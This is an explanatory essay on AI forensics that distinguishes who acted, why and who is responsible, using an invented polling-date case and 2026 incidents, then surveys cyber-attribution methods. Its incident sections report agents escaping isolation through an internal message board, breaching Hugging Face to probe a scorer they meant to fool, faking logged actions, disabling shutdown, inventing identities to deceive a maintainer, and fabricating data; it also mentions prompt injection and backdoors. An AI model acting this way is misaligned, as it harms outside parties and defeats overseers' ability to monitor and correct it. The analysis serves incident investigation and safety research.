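# Naming the cause when an AI system misbehaves: evidence, confidence and partisan pressure

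## What has to be established when an AI system misbehaves?

AI systems now answer questions for public agencies, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. When one of them does harm, somebody has to reconstruct what happened, and this work is called AI forensics. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, proposed it as a field, with sub-areas such as finding out who built a suspicious model and whether someone had hidden malicious behaviour in it. Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, reduced it to two questions, whether the AI system did it and why. They had to invent a case to try their ideas on. By 2026 there were real cases, including a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents. METR investigated that hack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning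 and collaboration* (2026).

### Who acted, why, and who must answer

Someone who says that an AI system "did it" may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. Actor attribution is a finding about who or what performed the action, such as this model, another model or a person. A causal explanation is a finding about why the action happened. Responsibility is a judgement about which person or organisation must answer for it, and it depends on law and duty as well as facts. In public argument, people tend to assume that settling one of these settles all three. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) makes all three part of the investigator's job.

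The evidence about who acted is usually much better than the evidence about why. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) rates documented incidents of 2026 on both, and reserves high confidence about why for cases with a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. Of the sixteen entries in its table, some of which cover several incidents, thirteen get a high rating for who acted and only one, an academic experiment on pricing, gets a high rating for why. In a more typical entry, an OpenAI model failed to get the county earnings data it had to fetch, supplied nine figures anyway, and stated that it had copied them from the website's chart. There is little doubt about which model did this, but the rating for why is low. The ratings are two people's judgements of a record that consists largely of what companies chose to disclose, so the exact counts matter little, but the gap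 is wide enough that it would remain even if other raters disagreed with a fair number of them.

Part of the reason is that the available methods are limited. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani, Overdorf and colleagues (2026) sorted forensic questions about AI by whether existing techniques can answer them. Established techniques can reconstruct which actions an AI system performed, because it leaves files, network traffic and log entries like any other computer program. Nobody has yet developed techniques for linking those actions to the input that triggered them.

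The cause of an incident can stay uncertain even when it is clear which system acted. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software around a model. It revised that judgement in September, after further tests, and concluded that the models had read the evidence selectively, in ways that favoured carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. It also conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and it found no single root cause. Lemieux and Abouzeid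 point out that the revision changed the causal explanation but not the attribution.

In July, while the cause was still unsettled, Anthropic announced that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although an outside partner had built the exercises. That is a sensible rule for repairs, but it does not determine blame or legal liability, which Lemieux and Abouzeid distinguish from the duty to prevent a repeat. Investigators do need to know the cause before they can attribute a malicious act by an AI system to a particular person, because, as Staeves and colleagues point out, only the link between the action and its cause makes this possible.

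Onlookers are likely to assign blame before that link is established. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants a story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to the hacking of bank accounts, and asked for scores from 0 to 100. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, the AI scored about 80 for causing the loss and 78 for blame, against 42 and 45 for the user. When the user had ordered the hacking, the blame scores were 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. The story told participants who had contributed what, which nobody knows at the start of a real case. If the result carries over, whoever supplies the first guess about how much the AI chose for itself will strongly influence who gets blamed.

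### An invented case: the wrong polling date

In an invented case, a state's election agency runs an AI assistant that answers voters' questions by text message in the last week before a state election. The assistant tells voters in one district that polling day is Wednesday, when it is Tuesday. Voters everywhere else in the state get the right answer. A reporter asks the assistant whether it has been telling voters Wednesday, and it says no. The governing party bought the assistant, and the district usually votes for the opposition.

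The assistant runs on a model, a program that an AI company built by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the output fitted the patterns in a large body of text, called the training data. The agency rents this model and adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions included in every conversation. It also gives the model a tool for looking up polling dates in the agency's table. A model that has tools and acts over many steps to complete a task is called an agent, and the assistant is a simple example. Before it answers, the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, which may not reflect what drove the answer. The surrounding software logs the voter's question, the instructions in force, the lookup result, the reasoning and the reply.

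Wednesday could have come in at any of these points. The denial needs a separate explanation, which may be mundane. A model can normally see only the current conversation. Unless the agency has given the assistant access to its earlier replies, it can't check what it told other people, and its flat "no" to the reporter may be no worse than a confident guess.

### The rival explanations

Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* describes a human version of this puzzle. A spreadsheet vanishes from an office, and network records show that a supervisor's computer deleted it. Susan, the supervisor, says that she did nothing to the file. She may have forgotten, she may be lying, someone may have tricked her into deleting it, or someone may have acted under her name. All four possibilities have counterparts in the polling case. But Lin notes that attribution in cyber security usually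 becomes a concern once investigators have determined that there was foul play. With an AI system, investigators often most want to know whether there was any.

A mistake here means a harmful action by a model that did not register that the action went against what its users or developers wanted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an agent with access to a user's machine that made unintended changes until the computer was unusable. Misalignment means that the model registered the conflict and acted anyway. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats mistakes and misalignment as separate areas of risk, alongside misuse by people and structural risks. Deception is a more specific term for behaviour that causes a false belief and occurs because it has that effect, so a false reply alone is not enough to establish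 it.

A faulty environment or instruction, such as Anthropic's open internet connection, is a defect in what people built around the model. Ezell and colleagues also describe how, in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, after a change to its system prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Tampering is a deliberate and unauthorised change by a person to a model, its data, its instructions or its records. Whether an edit like the one to Grok's prompt is tampering or a bad instruction therefore depends on whether the person who made it had permission, which the chatbot's replies can't show.

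Outsiders can also tamper with an AI system through prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant give away confidential data.

Sometimes what appears to be an AI is partly or wholly a person. In 2026 an agent published a blog post attacking a maintainer of the software project matplotlib who had closed the agent's code contribution. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The incident is the only entry in Lemieux and Abouzeid's table with a low rating for who acted.

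In the polling case, these explanations differ in what the records should contain, what the agency should do next, and who would welcome them.

| Explanation | What investigators would expect to find | What to do next | Who would welcome it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The table holds Tuesday. The model misreads it, perhaps because the district has another vote on Wednesday. Rewording the question often brings the right answer. | Take the date out of the model's hands and send a fixed text. Test similar districts. | The governing party, and opponents of new AI rules |
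| Faulty environment or instruction | Wednesday stands in the table or the system prompt. Any other model with the same setup repeats it. | Correct the entry and find out who checks such entries. | The AI company, and an opposition that calls the agency incompetent |
| Misalignment, including deception | The model had the right date and registered that voters needed it, yet sent the wrong one. The denial recurs even when the assistant has its earlier replies in view. | Withdraw the model and warn its developer and other users. | Campaigners for strict AI rules |
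| Tampering by an outsider | The errors start when a planted text or a strange login appears. | Close the route, call in cyber investigators and warn other states. | The governing party, which becomes a victim, and hawks on foreign interference |
| Tampering by an insider | A staff account made an edit that nobody approved. Log entries may be missing. | Suspend the account and move the records out of staff reach. | An opposition that suspects a plot against its voters |
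| A person posing as the AI | The agency's logs contain no such reply. The messages came from another number, or the screenshots are fakes. | Warn voters about the false channel and trace the sender. | The agency and the AI company |

Whatever the cause, the agency has to get the right date to the district at once, and it should copy the logs before anyone repairs anything. After that, the right fix depends on the cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating the motives of models, gives the example of a model that deletes its monitoring code. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the deletion was deliberate subversion, the model will get round the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive defences.

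More than one row of the table can apply to the same incident. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes that runs from training and design, through the conditions at the time, to an error in how the agent handled its input. An outsider might plant a false date on a web page, the agency's software might lack a filter for planted text, and the model might then trust the page over the official table. Tampering, a faulty setup and a mistake would all have contributed, and the denial might still come from the missing record of earlier replies. Real incidents can also have several causes. In July 2026, some agents took unsanctioned actions in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute found misconfigured prompts but reported that these did not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. Anthropic holds both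 that its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been sealed off and that its models were misaligned.

An investigator's access determines how many of these causes they can check. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and list five plausible causes: poisoned training examples, a corrupted entry in the document store, a prompt injection, a model update, and weak controls on the tool that moves money. The firm can go through its own logs and documents. Only the model's provider can examine the training examples, and an outside regulator may see only what the assistant told clients. The election agency is in the same position as the firm, so it could rule out its own table and prompt within hours and still be unable to assess the training data.

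### Why the same behaviour fits several motives

If the logs rule out tampering and impersonation, and the table and the system prompt were correct, then the model produced Wednesday by itself. The text messages still cannot show whether this was a mistake or misalignment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes this problem as "Behavior underdetermines motivation" and collects ten alarming cases for which researchers later found a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers had planted defamatory content about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like a cover-up for the company, but closer inspection showed that the model had taken the planted content for a prompt injection, which its training had taught it to ignore. In another, models working on maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, against instructions.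 They stopped disabling it once researchers made clear which instruction took priority.

The ten cases were chosen to support this point, so they do not show how often alarming behaviour is innocent. Anthropic's reassessment in September, by contrast, replaced a mild account with a worse one.

No one can look up a model's true motive to check an explanation against it. *Model Incrimination*, a research paper on the same problem, acknowledges that it has no ground truth about why a model acts, and so relies on independent experiments that support the same conclusion. As Staeves and colleagues explain, developers largely try out different training configurations and keep the most successful, so investigators can rarely tell from behaviour alone whether someone put a trait there on purpose or it emerged incidentally. A model might give the voter the same answer, "Wednesday", because it misread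 the table, because training had rewarded definite answers over admissions of doubt, or because someone had trained in a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as the name of the district. There may not even be a single motive to find, since one part of a model may drive an action while another part represents a negative judgement of it.

The size of the harm does not show whether the system was misaligned either. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment, because people easily reconstruct intentions after the event. If nobody specified beforehand what the system was supposed to do, almost any bad result will later look like a departure from it. The election agency's system prompt, as it stood before the first wrong message, is therefore important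 evidence, including any failure to specify what to do when two sources give different dates.

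## What did the incidents of 2026 show about naming a cause?

Nobody disputes that the agents in the largest incident of 2026 departed from their instructions, but the published explanations of why they did so still conflict. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. METR found that the prompts made the restriction to that weakness clear. Even so, about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

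### How OpenAI found out that it was the source

OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but that arrangement had been failing since May. OpenAI's technical report on the incident begins with an agent whose training task depended on online files it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, an internal service from which agents download software packages. It failed but left a file behind. Four days later another agent deliberately left a note there asking for a data file that its task required. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

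Staff saw parts of this as it happened. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board, and also noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. So they knew who was acting, and roughly how, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

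That advice is easier to criticise in hindsight, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking and an alert traced to one has an innocent explanation. But a much stronger warning followed on 4 July, when agent traffic overwhelmed Artifactory. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the vulnerabilities it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. A day later the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly blames weak escalation, because the leaders who handled the outage did not realise that the board existed or what it meant.

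From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems using login credentials found exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. Three days after cutting them off, Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company was confident that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from end to end, but said it did not know which model powered the agents. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had broken or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). Neither was right, because the agents were running on models inside their own developer's laboratory, with safeguards reduced for the test, and no human attacker was directing them. Hugging Face wrote throughout of an attacker with hostile intent, as almost any victim would, and so it did not suggest the true explanation.

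The notice of 16 July blamed no state or criminal group, although Hugging Face had informed law enforcement. Early coverage didn't name a culprit either. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) attributed the breach to an AI agent framework on 20 July, and eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* referred to unnamed attackers with an unidentified model. These are only two news items, and somebody may have guessed at a culprit elsewhere. Still, Hugging Face left the question open for five days when it could have speculated, which seems like a good decision. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier asked readers to imagine the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model, and predicted that it would have been an international crisis. Nothing in the notice would have contradicted someone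 who blamed such a model.

OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was involved in the Hugging Face breach. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials inside OpenAI, but at first nothing linked this to Hugging Face. The next day, while cleaning up, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its investigators had found that the attacker had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

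The link was strong because two companies had collected the evidence separately. Besides the matching credentials, Hugging Face had found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The name alone would have been weak grounds for an accusation, since intruders often route their traffic through other people's machines, as these agents did with a third party's server. Together with the credentials and the account, it made coincidence very unlikely.

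Hugging Face's account of the third parties took longer to get right. The agents had launched much of their attack from a hijacked program on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal's technology chief told Reuters, in a statement that Willison reproduces, that a customer had left the program open to anyone and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. On 29 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026), relying on an unnamed source, tied the program to CyberGym, which it described as the project behind ExploitGym. Readers could easily infer that the people who built the test had some part in the attack. Hugging Face corrected its own timeline the following day. According to Dubach's summary of the changes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, ExploitGym's maintainers had nothing to do with OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had set up the hijacked program and labelled it CyberGym,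 and it had an opening that the genuine CyberGym software lacks.

A label on a server was enough to put a research project under suspicion for about a day. Both companies also revised smaller points. OpenAI first described the main model as "pre-release" and a week later as a research prototype it had never meant to release. Hugging Face distinguished the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days the agents spent inside its systems. Dubach argues that such changes are not a failure of public reporting as long as they are dated, but that making them silently would have been.

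### Why the agents did it: three accounts

Once the actor was known, people wanted to know the motive. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI (2026) had already offered an explanation in its disclosure of 21 July, which said that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions and that all the evidence pointed to a narrow fixation on solving ExploitGym. OpenAI had connected the two incidents only the day before. Within a week, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* presented the theft of answers as fact.

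Hugging Face came to the same view in its technical timeline of 27 July, which Schneier quotes at length. It believed that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's reference solutions, and had carried out the whole intrusion to steal them. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by retrieving some of the agents' logs from the hijacked program and matching them with Hugging Face's own records. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the challenges and their solutions. This is good evidence of what the agents did. But the logs contained commands and test submissions, while OpenAI held the reasoning that the models had written before acting.

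METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did see that reasoning. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on the board. They concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and only secondarily by a search for answers.

Their explanation is as follows. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without hacking anything. They had also read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts, see that they had not used the specified weakness and fail them. Many had tasks they considered impossible, so they could not pass honestly either. To fool the scorer, they needed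 to know how it worked, and they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show them.

The agents were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening and passed.

METR's account of the immediate purpose is more convincing, mainly because an agent that already has the right answer has little reason to steal it. OpenAI confirmed in late August that most of the agents had the correct flag before the break-in. Hugging Face's inference was still reasonable, because an agent looking for answers and an agent looking for clues about the scorer would both open files with "ExploitGym" in their names. Telling the two apart required the agents' chains of thought, because no amount of detail about which files they opened would have been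 enough.

This depends heavily on the chains of thought and on how METR read them. There was far too much text for people to read in six days, so METR gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and warned that the model's summaries might be too charitable. Agents had also faked some of their recorded actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though as far as METR could tell, they did so only in small tests. METR could not run the main model again to see what would have changed its behaviour, because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

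OpenAI's report describes the agents' actions as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". This is an explanation of how the agents got into such a state more than a rival motive. OpenAI points first to tasks with no solution. None of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to appear on the board. OpenAI also searched the main model's training records and found that the model had probed off-limits infrastructure more often as training went on, and in some cases had earned a reward for it.

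More than 198 of the tasks may be impossible. According to METR, the benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken through the specified weakness, but OpenAI's models left only 22 per cent unsolved. A test that checks only the flag would count some cheats as solutions, which might explain part of the difference.

After the event, OpenAI also repeated ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software of its commercial products, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that the test conditions mattered, but it does not show what the agents were trying to achieve. Because the product setup differs from the test setup in several ways, the experiment also does not show which difference caused the drop.

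The written reasoning of many agents shows that they knowingly took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which the mild word "byproduct" could obscure. METR found that agents joined in after acknowledging that the attack was outside their task and unethical. One agent described by OpenAI wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. This is misalignment by the definitions used so far, and OpenAI also calls the behaviour misaligned. Other agents with the same kind of task read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to take part. Any single motive given for "the agents" is therefore an average over about 1,200 separate runs, including some in which the agents opposed the attack.

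The three accounts also differ in how far anyone outside OpenAI has checked them. Two organisations have examined the agents' immediate purpose, using different records. The claim that training rewarded this sort of behaviour rests on OpenAI's analysis alone, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Yet OpenAI's remedies depend on that claim. It is now training models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents without authority. If the agents had acted only to get the answer key, protecting it better would have been a simpler fix.

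### Anthropic's explanation changes between July and September

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The review began on 23 July, and the earliest incident it found dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In the most serious, a Claude model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it, Fortune (2026) reported. In another, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was not part of the exercise.

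Anthropic's first explanation, that the test setup had failed more than the models had, was plausible. The prompts told the models they were offline, and a model that believes this will assume that any system it can reach is part of the exercise. The models had also written repeatedly that they were in a simulation. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the prompts did not list which systems were in scope, so these models had been given less explicit limits than OpenAI's agents had.

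Anthropic moved away from this view in two steps. At the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* still listed a failure of operational security but added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. The full reassessment on 9 September called these biased reasoning and recklessness, and added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* notes that Anthropic attributed the attacks to a belief in a simulation in July, then attributed that belief to bias in September.

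Anthropic changed its mind largely because of a series of experiments, which Lemieux and Abouzeid summarise. In one, Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the package, was more willing to admit that it might have done harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. If a model's reports about its own beliefs depend on who it thinks will read them, then a transcript full of statements about a simulation is weak evidence that the model believed the targets were simulated.

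Other experiments changed one part of the situation at a time. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and treated being able to reach it as permission. When Anthropic added signs that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked significantly less often. Anthropic also put newer models into a recreation of the incidents, where they acted harmfully in about 30 per cent of runs, against about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The choice of model should have made little difference if the faulty setup explained everything, but even the newer models' 30 per cent would be hard to explain if the setup did not matter. Together, the results support the view that the setup and the model both contributed, without relying on what a model wrote about itself.

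It remains hard to say exactly what was wrong with Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in the letter from Rep. Casar's office, the model correctly saw that publishing the package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". This falls awkwardly between a mistake and misalignment. "Biased reasoning" is a fair name for how the model dismissed the possibility that its surroundings were real, but it does not explain where the bias came from.

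### The AI Security Institute's mixed picture

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident of its own on 4 August. The open internet connection can't excuse this one, because AISI had switched it on deliberately to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, spread across 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and the other two came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol.

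That leaves nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 actions belong to one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project, so they are not independent events. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

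AISI is certain which models did this. It uses "mixed picture" to describe the narrower question of when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world and how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The edited posts are hard to interpret on this question, even though they look like the work of an agent that knew it was deceiving a real person. An agent that took the maintainer for a character in the exercise would have had the same reason to edit them, because the maintainer would still have been an obstacle to its goal.

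AISI is more definite about the contributing causes. The agent was persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, the faulty prompts, which explain only part of the behaviour, had led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. No system monitored the runs in real time. A general security alert about traffic through Tor, a network that hides where connections come from, exposed the activity on 28 July. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI also states that nobody instructed the agent to deceive and that the deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task, which is close to OpenAI's wording.

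Mythos 5 attacked real targets in Anthropic's case, when its prompt wrongly told it that it was offline, and again in AISI's test, where internet access was part of the design. The second result makes it harder to blame the first set of incidents on one misconfigured connection. The comparison is limited, though, because both tests involved hacking tasks with safeguards off, and AISI warns that a few events under such specific conditions can't show how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

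### Who and why across sixteen entries

The three investigations ended in much the same position. Each company or institute could name the models with confidence, and each had an explanation that was disputed, revised or incomplete. The table of incidents by Lemieux and Abouzeid suggests that this is common. Sorted by how confident the two are about the reason, its sixteen entries fall out like this:

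| Confidence about why | Entries | Confidence about who | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | High | An academic experiment in which pricing agents colluded |
| Medium | 7 | High in six, high to medium in one | Hugging Face ("contested"); Anthropic's four incidents ("revised"); AISI's test ("mixed picture"); probing of public data providers; instructions to conceal mistakes; a refusal that spread through a shared notebook; simulated fraud and sabotage |
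| Low | 8 | High in six, medium in one, low in one | Invented earnings data; a model that uploaded a file in order to cite it; an agent that deleted other jobs; a self-written persona; a software repository used as a message board; public file sharing; a rationalised price-fixing scheme; the blog post against a matplotlib maintainer |

Some of the gap between the two ratings comes from Lemieux and Abouzeid's requirement of a controlled comparison or outside corroboration. Seven of the eight low entries rest essentially on a developer's own disclosure, which can't meet that requirement however careful the developer was. The three large incidents, where outsiders or governments investigated or experiments followed, were all rated medium. The low ratings therefore partly reflect how little most of these cases have been investigated, and more work might raise some of them. The ratings for who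 acted also concern a fairly easy question, whether an autonomous agent performed the actions. They do not measure how hard it was to find out whose agent it was.

The selection of cases matters more. Lemieux and Abouzeid included only incidents that somebody had noticed and publicly documented between February and September 2026, with a primary source available. They left out incidents known only from the press and those in which a person had directed the misuse. Their table has no cases in which agents faced the same pressures and behaved well, and only AISI reported its total number of runs. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that the table therefore can't show how common such behaviour is or what conditions produce it.

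The same selection probably makes naming the actor look easier than it is. Most entries come from developers describing their own models, and developers have the logs, which usually gives them much more evidence than a victim has. Before 20 July, Hugging Face had thousands of recorded actions but could not name the model behind them. If the agents' developer had not noticed its side of the incident, or had not disclosed it, the case might have stayed at "not known".

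## How do cyber investigators name an attacker, and how have they been misled?

Like Hugging Face, victims of ordinary hacking usually start with a detailed record of what the intruder did but don't know who it was. Investigators have decades of practice identifying attackers from such records, though attackers have been misleading them for nearly as long.

### The Q Model

The best-known account of how investigators name an attacker is *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), which draws on company reports and interviews with analysts. Its Q Model, named mainly after the word "questions", sorts investigators' questions by level.

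At the tactical level, investigators ask how the intruder got in, what code ran and which servers it contacted. They can often answer these questions from files and logs. At the operational level, they look at the attack as a whole, asking whether it belonged to a larger campaign and what the attacker needed to know beforehand. The answers can narrow the list of suspects. The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, needed technical details of the particular motors in the plant and, very probably, centrifuges of the same type to test it on. Few governments and no private group could have managed that, so the list of suspects was short.

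The strategic level covers who was responsible and why. The evidence is thinnest here because, as Rid and Buchanan put it, "Exploit code rarely reveals motivation." They expect uncertainty to grow as an investigation moves from technical questions to political ones, as it did in the AI incidents of 2026. Investigators don't have to work through the levels in order. A diplomatic crisis may lead someone to look for an intrusion before any alarm goes off, and technicians may go back to look for a particular trace because of a theory about who did it.

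A wider range of sources helps most at the upper levels. In 1998, investigators discovered that foreign spies had been taking data from the US Defense Department, NASA and several universities. The FBI started with the digital traces. A military unit then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which it used to check whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. Together, these sources allowed investigators to attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, which the digital traces alone had not.

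Rid and Buchanan conclude that attribution is a matter of degree and that "attribution is what states make of it". They mean that governments decide how much effort to put into an investigation and when a finding is good enough to act on, not that governments can choose the culprit. A finding gets better with more skilled people, more time and more sources, and worse with a more careful adversary. Governments spend more when the damage is greater, so an unattributed attack may be one that nobody paid to investigate. In AI incidents, outsiders often lack access, which they can't buy.

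Rid and Buchanan count communicating the result as part of attribution, and the tail of the Q in their model stands for it. They contrast two American efforts. In October 2012 the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described a virus that had struck the Saudi state oil company, and a few paragraphs later mentioned Iran's ambitions in cyberspace. The press took this as an accusation, but Panetta had offered no evidence. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers in an indictment that listed victims, stolen files and dates. The indictment contained less forensic detail than a private company, Mandiant, had published about the same unit fifteen months earlier, but it made the accusation more credible. Publishing detail also lets other investigators find errors and lets other possible victims protect themselves. It can also produce new evidence, because the attackers have to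 react. When the security company Kaspersky exposed a spying operation called Careto, the operators dismantled it within an hour.

### The indicators, and how easily attackers can fake them

In September 2018 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*. ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework* page describes the guide as a set of best practices and a simple rubric for naming attackers when information is incomplete or contradictory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), which summarises the method, investigators look at five kinds of evidence before they state a conclusion and their confidence in it:

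| Indicator | What investigators look for | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tradecraft | The attacker's habits and techniques | Others can copy a habit once someone has described it in public |
| Malware | Code shared with earlier attacks | Much hacking code is so common that it identifies nobody |
| Infrastructure | Servers and web addresses used before | The attacker may have hijacked them from someone else |
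| Intent | Who had a reason to choose this victim | Several parties may have a reason, and one may want another to get the blame |
| External sources | Reports by security companies, researchers and the press | They may all repeat one original guess |

The guide treats tradecraft as the most important of these, because people find it harder to change their habits than their tools. But malware can be strong evidence when the code is rare. Researchers were reasonably certain that Stuxnet's authors had also written Duqu, a spying program, because the two programs shared important modules that were not widely available.

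Investigators also use smaller clues about an attacker's language and working habits. A post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) explains that files can retain a user name, a language setting or an organisation's name from the computer they were made on. The five Chinese officers' servers went quiet at night, at weekends and during lunchtime in Shanghai. Careto's code contained Spanish slang that a foreigner would be unlikely to use. Rid and Buchanan say such clues are easy to fake, but investigators still rely on them to support a theory they already hold.

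Some attackers plant false evidence, known as a false flag, so that investigators blame the wrong party. In 2015 a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate attacked the French broadcaster TV5Monde and filled its social media accounts with Islamic State propaganda. Investigators later attributed the attack to Russia, according to *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020). *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016) stresses that every step of attribution is inexact and needs interpretation, though several indicators together may give a more coherent picture. Combining indicators helps only if they are independent, and a forger who has studied one group can fake its language settings, code and working hours all at once.

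The best evidence is often something the attacker left by mistake. According to the ODNI guide, which Eichensehr quotes, almost all successful attributions came from attackers' lapses in security. For example, the man who ran Silk Road, an online drugs market, advertised it under a user name he also used in a post asking for technical help, and that post gave an email address containing his real name. Such a lapse is convincing because no one would want to leave it, but a good forger would try to make a planted clue look like one.

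### Analysis of competing hypotheses

A forged clue fits the theory that the forger wants investigators to adopt, so investigators need a method that does not favor a theory just because the evidence fits it. Richards Heuer, who had worked for the CIA, described one called the analysis of competing hypotheses in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every reasonable explanation, then asks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them, however striking, does not help the analyst choose between them. The leading explanation is the one with the least evidence against it, and the analyst then checks how much the result depends on one or two items that might be wrong or forged.

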